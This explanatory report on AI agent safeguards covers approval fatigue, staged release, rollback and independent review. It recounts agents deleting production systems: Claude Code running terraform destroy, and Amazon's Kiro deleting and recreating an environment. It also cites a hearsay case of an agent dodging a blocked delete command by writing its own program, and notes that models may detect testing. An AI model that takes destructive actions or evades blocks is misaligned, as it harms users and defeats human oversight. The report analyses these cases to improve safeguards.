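Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost a live site in a similar way, although he was watching when it happened. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses, and its course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and relies on a "state file" listing what already exists.

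Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how he used Claude Code to add a second website from a new laptop in February 2026. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate, but he combined it with the existing site's to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The Terraform state file was still on his old computer, so the tool found no record of the existing infrastructure and began building everything again. He told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan listed about a hundred items instead of the five or six he expected, but the agent was already creating them because he had switched off its permission prompts.

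He stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the file into the working folder. The agent then suggested a single command, `terraform destroy`, as a simpler way to clean up, and he agreed that this made sense. Terraform was now using the old state file, which listed the real site's resources, so the command deleted the site.

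At PocketOS, no one saw the request before it took effect. Grigorev saw and approved the command, but his approval was no safeguard because he misunderstood what it would delete. A person approving a deletion needs a list of what will be deleted. Terraform can produce one, and seeing the course database on it would probably have stopped him.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted the nightly backups along with the database, but it still held a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. Like PocketOS, he recovered through a copy he hadn't known about and couldn't have counted on. He paid about 10% more on his cloud bill for faster support and got his data back after 24 hours, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

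Grigorev blamed himself. His case is the closer of the two to erosion, because he had switched off one check and rejected advice to keep another, both for convenience. Afterwards he turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He also set up backups outside Terraform's control, with a nightly job that restores a copy of the database and tries to read from it.

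He still kept both projects in a single AWS account, because a second one seemed too much work for one person. Yet he said in the interview that any serious system should give an agent in development no path to production at all, since a capable agent that can't run one command may find another that does the same thing. His example, from a social-media post, was an agent that got round a blocked delete command by writing a small program to do the deleting. The example is hearsay, but the reasoning holds without it. Sharing an account is a defensible choice for a free course with tested backups, but it would be a poor one for a company holding other people's bookings.

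### Amazon's outages

Amazon has disputed whether AI caused its outages. In December 2025, AWS customers in one of its 39 regions briefly lost Cost Explorer, which shows their spending. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deal with a problem "without intervention". Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

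The accounts are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, summarising the newspaper's story, reports that significant changes normally needed several people's approval, but that Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended, and so never triggered the sign-off. If that is right, the bad configuration removed the approval requirement, and the agent then did what that requirement was there to prevent. According to Gizmodo, Amazon told the newspaper it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved, so Amazon accepts that they were.

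Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but the risk also depends on how likely the role's user is to make such a mistake. As an invented example, suppose that 100 engineers have too much access, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance a month of causing an accident with it. The company can expect one accident in about eight years. If agents working under the same roles are 20 times as likely to cause one, it can expect one every five months. Excess access that did no harm for years can therefore become a serious problem without anyone changing a permission, so "misconfigured access" and "AI" are both fair descriptions of the cause.

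The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage involving AI, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". According to Gizmodo, that event didn't affect any "customer-facing AWS service", so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an AWS outage.

Amazon added safeguards that included "mandatory peer review for production access". *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026), a critical commentary by a consultant on cloud costs, restates this as peer review of AI-generated changes. That would mean a colleague checks every such change, whereas a review of access may happen only once, when an engineer receives a role. Amazon's wording doesn't make clear which it meant.

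In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site then had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

An internal Amazon document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting to discuss the incidents, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon replied publicly that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

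Most of this can be true at once, because the document covered more than half a year and Amazon's reply covered about a week. "AI-assisted" is also a much wider category than "AI-written", since it includes an engineer who asks a chatbot what to do and then types the command. But Amazon also maintained that the cause of that one incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the bad advice. Its better point is that its systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, which would have been a fault whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

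Amazon then imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, according to internal documents described in the press. Engineers had to document each change and pass automated checks, and NDTV reported that every change needed two reviews. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, called this "controlled friction". Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, and specifically denied that junior engineers needed a senior colleague's signature on AI-assisted changes. The denial is consistent with the reset, which applied to changes in important systems whether or not AI had written them.

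Amazon doesn't seem to have published any results, although the 90 days should have ended in June. A fall in outages alone wouldn't show that the reviews worked. If the reset halved both the number of changes and the number of severe incidents, each change would be as risky as before. Engineers might also rush out the postponed changes once the reset ended. Amazon would have to report incidents per change before, during and after the reset.

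The extra reviewers may also not read the code carefully. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who said people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Quinn objected that peer review needs the kind of employees Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, though the first 14,000 were mostly middle managers, and nobody has shown that the cuts made reviewers scarcer. A second reviewer helps most when working independently. If two independent reviewers each miss half of the dangerous changes, together they miss a quarter, but if the second approves changes just because the first did, they still miss half.

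### Actions that used to need a person

In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said their organisation's AI could now decide and act alone in cases that would have needed human approval a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

The 70% is a share of organisations, so it doesn't measure how many actions no longer need approval or how risky those actions are. A company that lets an agent sort support tickets without approval counts the same as one that lets it change live systems. Around three in ten would allow an agent to change a production environment, or run a security investigation, with nobody checking. Some of the 70% may have dropped approvals for good reasons, after reviewers found nothing to reject for months.

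Organisations that removed approval without being able to audit the results are harder to excuse. If 70% removed some approvals and 51% couldn't confirm that they could audit everything, at least 21% must be in both groups, because the two shares add to 121%. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 36%. An organisation in both groups can't easily check whether its agents were reliable enough to act without those approvals.

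Respondents also said that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz he thinks this happens because organisations don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to lock it down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells ways of restricting access, but his explanation of how a pilot's temporary permissions become permanent is believable. In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

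### Approval by habit

A person assigned to approve requests may stop checking them. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row expects the next to be harmless too, and reading each one carefully takes time and almost never reveals a problem.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or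 more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%).

Replacing human review with software is one way a review step can disappear, and this experiment is good evidence that it can also be an improvement. But Anthropic sells the software, and no independent group seems to have repeated the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so their mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers may read more carefully when their own database is at risk. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Auto mode also let through 11% of the dangerous commands, which is far too many for it to compensate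 for giving an agent access to everything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, much as Grigorev's did. Anthropic says Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass the checks entirely.

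The evidence for asking people to approve only consequential actions is suggestive, not conclusive. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual prompts, so they evidently do read some requests. But people reject plans over taste as well as safety, and judging a plan is different from judging a command. A proper test would randomly assign people to approve either every action or only risky ones, then plant the same dangerous request in both groups. Nobody seems to have published one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who does this by leaving routine coding to auto mode and switching back to manual approval when the work affects other teams.

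Sending only the riskiest requests for approval also gives the supervisor time to check them. Suppose a supervisor at the broadband company has an hour a day for approvals. If the assistant sends 400 requests, that leaves nine seconds for each. If it sends only the 20 riskiest, such as refunds above £30 or a refund straight after a change of address, the supervisor has three minutes for each and can open the customer's account. The other 380 then depend on the billing system's caps, which have to limit a customer's total refunds as well as each payment, because a fraudster who learns of the £30 threshold will ask for £29 repeatedly.

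Even with 20 requests a day, the supervisor may stop reading them after a few months without a problem. The company can test for this by occasionally adding plainly wrong requests, with the payment disabled, and counting how many the supervisor approves.

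## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A supervisor who approves refunds one at a time can judge each one correctly and still not notice that a new version of the assistant proposes twice as many as the old one. To detect the change, the broadband company has to run the two versions side by side. Software can compare their results, widen the release while the results stay within agreed limits, and restore the old version when they don't.

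### A release that can stop itself

Suppose the company is moving the assistant to a newer language model. The old version pays about 100 refunds a day in 40,000 conversations, or one in 400. With invented limits, the release could go like this:

| Stage | What the new version handles each day | Normal number of refunds | Release stops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Copies of 400 conversations, with its replies hidden and its refund tool disconnected | 1 (recorded, not paid) | 5 |
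| Canary release | 400 real conversations (1%) | 1 | 5 |
| Wider release | 4,000 (10%) | 10 | 20 |
| Full release | 40,000 | 100 | 150 |

The early limits allow a larger proportional increase, because a count as low as one refund a day can rise to three by chance. The company would set similar limits for replies that fail to arrive, requests for a human, complaints, and attempts to open the wrong customer's account. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, suggests data-leak alerts and unusual patterns of tool use as triggers for a rollback.

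When the assistant crosses a limit, the software should first send new conversations to the old version and then alert the engineer on call and the manager who owns the system. If it only sends an alert, the faulty version keeps running until somebody reads the message and decides what to do.

The company can restore the old version only if it has kept that version's model, instructions and data connections ready, which it can't do once the supplier has retired the model. AWS documentation lists two alternatives: a fallback, which replaces the model with a simpler method, and "roll through", which moves on to the next version. The assistant's fallback would be to pass website chats to staff. That would add 20,000 conversations a day to the 20,000 they already handle, so a manager might be tempted to leave a faulty assistant running. Rolling through could mean relying on a version that has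 had even less testing.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses, since staff can check the outputs before anyone acts on them. Shadow mode works well for a system that gives one answer at a time, such as a sepsis alert, but less well for conversations, because a customer's second message responds to the old version's reply, which the new version might never have given.

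Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, uses canary releases for assistants much like the broadband company's. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tested versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The team dropped versions that did badly on prepared tests, launched the others at 1% of traffic and then increased their share. It monitored customer satisfaction, errors, transfers to staff and the share of customers who didn't need help from a person. The satisfaction score rose by 37 points, and the share who didn't need a person rose by 29 points.

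Any one of these measures can be misleading. Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can raise satisfaction with an agent by handing the hard cases to people. Users can also like a faulty version, as they seemed to in the A/B test of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The paper reports the gains but not how many releases the bank stopped, so it is better evidence that staged release is practical at this scale than that it prevents harm.

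### How long a canary has to run

A canary can't reveal a fault until enough people have run into it. Suppose the old version produces a bad outcome in 1% of cases, and the company wants to know whether the new one does so in 2%. It chooses a 5% significance level, which means that one comparison in 20 will raise a false alarm when the versions are equally good. It also chooses 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a real doubling. The number of cases needed in each group is then approximately:

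*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02, this gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases. A canary that receives 100 cases a day needs about 23 days to reach that number. After two days it has 200 cases, which is only enough to reliably detect a rise to about 6% or more.

| Bad outcomes, old and new version | Cases needed in each group | Days at 100 cases a day |
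|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 97 | 1 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 3 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 77 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 235 |

A case counts toward the comparison only if someone finds out how it ended. The broadband company's canary gets 400 conversations a day, but the company's two reviewers read only 100 a day in total, split evenly between the two versions. At 50 conversations per version per day, the comparison takes 46 days.

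*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new version 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. At the broadband company, 5% of traffic over two days is 4,000 conversations. Two days is easily long enough to detect a doubling in something software can count in every conversation, such as failed replies, but much too short to detect errors that only a reviewer would recognise.

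A slow canary still limits the damage. If the new version's error rate is 2%, it will produce 46 bad outcomes in 2,300 cases, 23 more than the old version would. A full release would produce 400 extra bad outcomes a day.

The company could also shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms. Researchers use the 5% level because false findings are harmful, but a false alarm here only delays a good version. If the company accepts a one-in-five chance of a false alarm and looks only for increases, it needs about 840 cases in each group, or a little over eight days.

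The calculation assumes that the company compares the groups once, at the end. If it checks every day for 23 days and stops at the first result past the 5% line, it will withdraw roughly a quarter of the versions that are no worse. Some statistical tests allow for repeated checking, but they can also produce too many false alarms. In an older account of its staged releases, Uber reported that one such test had a false-alarm rate of just over 30% because it treated separate sessions by the same user as unrelated. Correcting the test reduced the rate to 5%.

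The two versions also have to run at the same time. If the company raises its prices during the canary, complaints will increase whichever version customers get, so last month's complaint rate is a poor baseline. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) says researchers have given little formal attention to canary releases of models when the underlying data are changing, and calls fixed observation periods and rollback margins "operational folklore".

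A fault in Claude Code shows that bugs can pass the checks made before release. In April, after two months of complaints that the tool had got worse, Willison (2026) summarised the causes, which were three faults in the software around the model. One change was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent seemed forgetful. Anthropic reported that the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, and that two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce.

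According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public, and its tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. By the formula above, distinguishing a version that gives good answers 87% of the time from one that does so 90% of the time takes about 1,800 cases in each group. Anthropic has since promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a version runs for a while before it is released more widely.

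### Uber's default checks

Uber built gradual release into Michelangelo, the platform its teams already used to train and run machine-learning models for more than 400 purposes. *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, which Uber published in October 2025, describes the platform's safety checks. Every release gets automatic data-quality checks, system monitoring with alerts, and a gradual rollout that reverses itself if it crosses a limit. Teams can add unit tests, deeper evaluation on past data and more detailed monitoring.

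When a launch is close, a team too busy to think about safety will still get a gradual rollout if that is the default and nobody turns it off, but it will miss any check it has to opt into. Uber ran company-wide programmes in which platform engineers helped teams write tests and set up monitoring, which suggests that making those checks available wasn't enough.

Uber described some form of validation before production as mandatory, but shadow testing was not yet part of every critical online use. It ran automatically for supported uses and was part of more than 75% of critical online uses, and Uber planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025.

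To measure coverage, Uber tracked four indicators:

- the share of production models evaluated in the past 30 days
- the share of deployments tested in shadow mode on live traffic
- the share of code covered by unit tests
- the share of production models with active performance monitoring and alerts

The indicators feed into one score, and by mid-2025 more than 75% of critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level, which Uber didn't define. The indicators measure whether a check took place, so a model that performed badly in last week's evaluation still counts as evaluated. Teams get full credit for shadow testing if they run their own experiments on business results such as conversion rates, even though those experiments have to show users the new model's output, which shadow testing is meant to prevent.

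Uber's main claim about results is that problems which used to last for days now come to light within hours, but it gave no count of incidents or rollbacks before and after the change. It named limits on error rates, response times and processor use as triggers for automatic rollback, and a model that quickly returns wrong arrival times could stay within all three. Uber also monitors the predictions themselves, and alerts can block a release in high-risk cases. The account is good evidence that a large company can make staged release routine without relying on each team's goodwill, but weak evidence of how much harm this prevents.

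### What a high rollback rate means

Sinch, which sells companies messaging and voice services for reaching customers, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in January 2026. An independent panel recruited them from organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). Of those whose organisations had a customer-facing agent in production, 74% said they had withdrawn one. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) puts the share at 81% for organisations that called their safeguards fully mature.

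Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% of its 2,527 respondents had an agent in production. Of those, 74% had withdrawn one, which is about 46% of the whole sample. The survey asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure", so a one-hour return to the previous version counts the same as a permanent shutdown.

Sinch's preferred explanation for the 81% is better detection. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, said in a statement quoted by Customer Experience Dive that the most advanced organisations are "seeing failures sooner". This is plausible, since technical leaders reported more rollbacks than business leaders (77% against 69%), perhaps because they hear about more of them. But the survey didn't measure undetected failures, so it can't show that less mature organisations have more of them.

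Another explanation is that organisations with mature safeguards run more agents. Sinch found that the average deployment covered 3.3 channels, such as web chat and WhatsApp. If each channel had an independent one-in-three chance of a withdrawal, an organisation with 3.3 channels would have a 74% chance of at least one, and one with four channels would have an 80% chance. That small difference in the number of channels would account for nearly the whole gap. Sinch did find that financial firms with more mature safeguards were further along in deployment.

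The order of events could also matter. A company that withdraws an agent after a data leak may then spend a year improving its safeguards. By January 2026 it would appear in the survey as a mature organisation that had rolled back an agent, even though the rollback happened before the improvements.

Morris has also argued that if governance were the fix, mature teams would roll back less often, and that the real problem is unreliable data, workflows and integrations. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. The argument also overlooks that a rollback can show governance working, because someone noticed a fault that the checks before release had missed and withdrew the agent. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive that the high rollback rate was almost a positive for this reason.

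The gap between 74% and 81% is small compared with the regional range, from 63% in North America to 83% in Asia-Pacific. Much of the gap is probably due to more deployments and earlier incidents, and some of it to better detection. The figures don't show that governance makes no difference. Sinch could test these explanations by asking how many agents each organisation had run, for how long, and whether the company or a customer noticed the fault first.

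### New York's permanent beta

New York City's MyCity chatbot had user ratings and weekly performance reports, but the city doesn't seem to have set a threshold for taking it offline. The city launched it in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. On 29 March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it gave unlawful advice. It told businesses they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

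Mayor Eric Adams kept New York City's malfunctioning AI chatbot online and promised to fix it, The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported. The city changed the warning on the page to call the chatbot "a beta product" and told people not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked, the chatbot said it could be used for professional business advice.

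Despite its "beta" label, the chatbot was effectively in production, because anyone could ask it a real question. Adams argued that the tool needed real-world use to improve, and the city did improve some answers. The city could have learned much the same from a trial in which staff checked each reply. Instead, in March 2025, it extended the chatbot from business rules to city services in general.

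The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that officials had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. People asked it just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 35 a day, so one employee could have read every answer. Of the 70 people who rated an answer, 50 gave it a thumbs down. The auditors counted this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure is a good estimate of dissatisfaction, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating and people who leave none aren't necessarily satisfied.

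The city and the auditors also disagreed about accuracy. The city claimed more than 95%, but the auditors got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August when they divided by the number of questions asked. The city's report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors received different answers to the same question. The auditors recommended red-teaming. The city replied that it already did this, but for the 2023 testing it supplied only a one-page summary, which was not detailed enough for the auditors to judge the testing.

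The city shut down the chatbot because of a budget gap. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February, 22 months after the first report that the chatbot gave unlawful advice, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

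The city has been slow to set up an office that could act sooner next time. A law passed in 2025 requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of city agencies' tools and handle complaints about them. The office has a budget for six employees and was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

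### What a rollback leaves behind

Taking MyCity offline couldn't help a business owner who had already followed its advice. Lonkar (2026) likewise notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a rollback restores an agent's earlier configuration but can't reverse its external effects. The number of such harms is roughly the number of cases per day, times the failure rate, times the number of days until somebody withdraws the system.

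Suppose the broadband company's new version shows a customer somebody else's bill once in every 1,000 conversations, and the company finds out after five days. A canary with 400 conversations a day will have exposed about two bills, and a full release about 200. The canary prevents 99% of the exposures, but rolling back can't undo the two that happened. In Sinch's survey, exposure of personal data was the most common reason for withdrawing an agent, cited by 31% of organisations with an agent in production.

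Some harms appear too late to show up in a canary's results. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong end date for a contract, the customer may not find out until the final bill arrives six weeks later, after a 23-day canary has ended. Other harms may never appear in monitoring. If a screening tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, for example, the applicant has no way of knowing that the tool was at fault. A canary can also miss attacks, because few attackers will be in the 1% of traffic that gets the new version.

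Testing before launch also has gaps. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, the US standards agency. They concluded that controlled tests can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model can respond differently to the same input. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently after release. Monitoring after release is therefore necessary, but Rao and colleagues described its methods as immature and treated it as an addition to testing before launch.

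For the broadband company, the choice depends on how soon a failure shows and whether anyone can repair it. It can reasonably use a canary to check whether the new version is slower or passes too many customers to staff, because those problems show up within a day or so and do little lasting damage. But before any real customer uses it, a tester should sign in as one customer and try to see another's bill, and the evaluation should include plenty of questions about contract dates.

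## Independent review with the power to stop a release

Software can withdraw a new version of the broadband company's assistant when refunds double, but a person has to decide before launch whether the assistant should pay refunds at all. If the product manager decides, they must weigh the risk of fraud against a launch date they have promised to meet. Some hospitals and banks give such decisions to people outside the product team.

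Plenty of organisations have a committee that could in theory refuse a release. A gate has held up in practice if it meets three conditions:

- Reviewers have used it to refuse or delay real releases.
- Every exception leaves a record, with the name of whoever allowed it.
- It has gone on working under commercial or political pressure to let things through.

A committee that has never rejected a project may still be doing its job, because teams that expect a hard review prepare for it and drop weak projects early. But it should at least have sent some projects back for more work. If a committee sends back one project in ten on average, the chance that it sends back none of 50 in a row is only about 0.5%.

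OpenAI's hands-on testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but they could only advise the company, which launched it anyway. The federal deadline for agencies to bring their AI systems into compliance or stop using them worked better. The Department of Labor paused or ended every use that fell short, but other agencies avoided the deadline by reclassifying their systems.

### Duke's four stages

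Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, reviews its clinical algorithms through a process called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, which Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, presented as a model for other hospitals. By Duke Health's own description, a committee keeps a registry of algorithms and evaluates them at checkpoints, whether Duke developed them or bought them. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a review of research on the subject, divides the process into four phases:

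| Stage | What happens | What the committee can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The team tests the algorithm on past patients' records | Whether it would have been accurate, at Duke and on outside data |
| Silent evaluation | It runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see the output | Whether it is still accurate on live data |
| Effectiveness evaluation | Some clinicians use it in their work | Whether they act on it sensibly and care improves |
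| General deployment | It goes into routine use | Whether it keeps working |

In an invented example, a hospital that admits 50 patients a day runs a sepsis alert in a silent trial for eight weeks. Of the 2,800 patients, 84 develop sepsis. The alert flags 280 patients, including 63 of the 84 with sepsis (75%). With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 65% to 83%, so a committee that wanted to be sure of at least 70% would have to extend the trial.

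The hospital can't measure this as cleanly once doctors see the alerts, because they will treat some flagged patients early enough to prevent sepsis. Those alerts will look like mistakes, which lowers the alert's measured accuracy. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the 63, only 64 patients develop it, and the alert appears to have caught 43 of them, or 67%.

A silent trial can't show what doctors will do with the alerts. The tool would raise about four false alarms a day, and doctors might soon ignore every alert, including the correct ones. That is the reason to have some clinicians use the tool before everyone does.

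Duke's committee decides what passes by judgement. *AEGIS*, which proposes a more automated process, contrasts this with its own fixed thresholds. These sort each new version of a model into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. In a test on sepsis models, one version received only conditional approval because data differed between sites, and another went to clinical review because it did worse than a fixed reference. A numerical threshold is harder to argue down in the week before a launch, but a committee can notice a harm that nobody thought to measure. A hospital could use both by letting the committee refuse a model that meets the threshold but not approve one that misses it.

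### Counting refusals

Bedoya and colleagues began adding models to the process in January 2021 and were managing 52 when they described it. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* calls its checkpoints "stop points". Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke's AI evaluation programme, has since said the portfolio includes more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

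Both figures count the tools under oversight. Duke doesn't seem to have published how many tools the committee has changed, delayed, refused or retired, or how often it has allowed an exception. The number of tools could double under a strict committee with many applicants or under one that approves everything. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Duke's carefully designed review process can stop a release. Publishing how many tools are registered, approved, sent back and refused each year would answer most of that question without identifying any tool or vendor.

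Duke's review process has held up better over time. It is nearly six years old and has lasted through the rush to generative AI. Eric Poon, a senior Duke physician, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Health’s Eric Poon, M.D., on Roll-Out of AI-Based Documentation Tool* that Duke set up the process before generative AI became "the hot thing to pursue", and that AI tools go through it before deployment.

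The committee's independence is less clear. Duke AI Health's *Building Better Guardrails for Algorithmic Medicine* names Duke Health's chief health information officer as one of the committee's two chairs. Somebody that senior can enforce a refusal, but may also be responsible for getting new technology to clinicians. There is no sign that this has affected a decision. A committee made up entirely of outsiders might also have less influence.

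Generative tools need different tests, because a drafted note can be wrong in many more ways than a sepsis score. Duke researchers have published two sets. One set, for tools that write notes from recorded appointments, combines expert review, automated scoring and simulations, according to *Duke debuts frameworks to assess ambient AI tools* in Becker's Hospital Review. In the other study, the researchers compared AI-drafted replies to patients' messages with doctors' feedback and found that the tone and readability were generally strong but some replies were incomplete. Raths reports in *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* that the researchers want hospitals to use such tests before and after deployment.

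The finding about incomplete replies is evidence that Duke's researchers look for faults and publish them. If Duke then held the tool back until the replies improved, that would be evidence that its review can stop a release, but the published accounts don't show whether it did. Duke's registry could also miss clinical use of general chatbots, the problem that VA's inspectors found.

Unlike Duke, UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, has published a count of its AI deployment outcomes. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* lists ten deployments, two retirements and one "successful non-deployment" across nine applications, which included tools for sepsis, falls and opioid abuse. Counting a non-deployment as a success is a good sign, because a committee that measures its work only by launches has a reason to approve them.

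The two retirements are weaker evidence than they look, because UW Health used the word for tools it no longer needed, not tools it withdrew for errors or poor performance. It also gave tools already in use a shorter review, which is a reasonable way to start but leaves the oldest systems the least examined. That leaves one application out of nine that reached the gate and didn't go through, which is limited but real evidence.

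### Model validation in banks

Banks have had independent review for much longer, because a bad model can cost them a lot of money. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the classic American guidance on it in 2011, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It covered any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

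The regulators asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models, including those still in development and those recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the dates of past and planned validations, the people responsible and any exceptions to policy. The amount of work a model needed depended on its complexity and the damage it could do. Many banks applied this by sorting their models into risk tiers.

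Validation means checking that a model works as intended, and the regulators wanted it done by people who hadn't built the model, didn't use it and had no stake in the result. They excluded users because a lending department, for example, will question a model that rejects too many of its customers but is less likely to question one that approves too many. Banks also had to validate their own use of models they bought.

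The 2011 guidance called the aim "effective challenge", which requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch lacks the incentive to object, one who doesn't understand the model can't identify its problems, and one whom nobody listens to can't get them fixed. The regulators suggested judging influence by instances in which validation had led a bank to change a model or how it used one, much like checking whether a release gate has ever stopped a release.

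If validators found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was supposed to forbid its use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. The bank was supposed to reject models that couldn't be fixed. Control staff were to have authority to restrict use. They could also grant exceptions, but only temporarily, with a timetable for finishing the validation and limits on what the model could do in the meantime. Internal auditors would then check whether the bank was following these rules.

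Model validation at banks is, on paper, the strongest check in this section, and its treatment of exceptions is especially good. It is much harder to tell how often validators have stopped a model, because banks don't normally publish their validation reports. Two banks can have the same policy even if validators block one model in five at one bank and none at the other.

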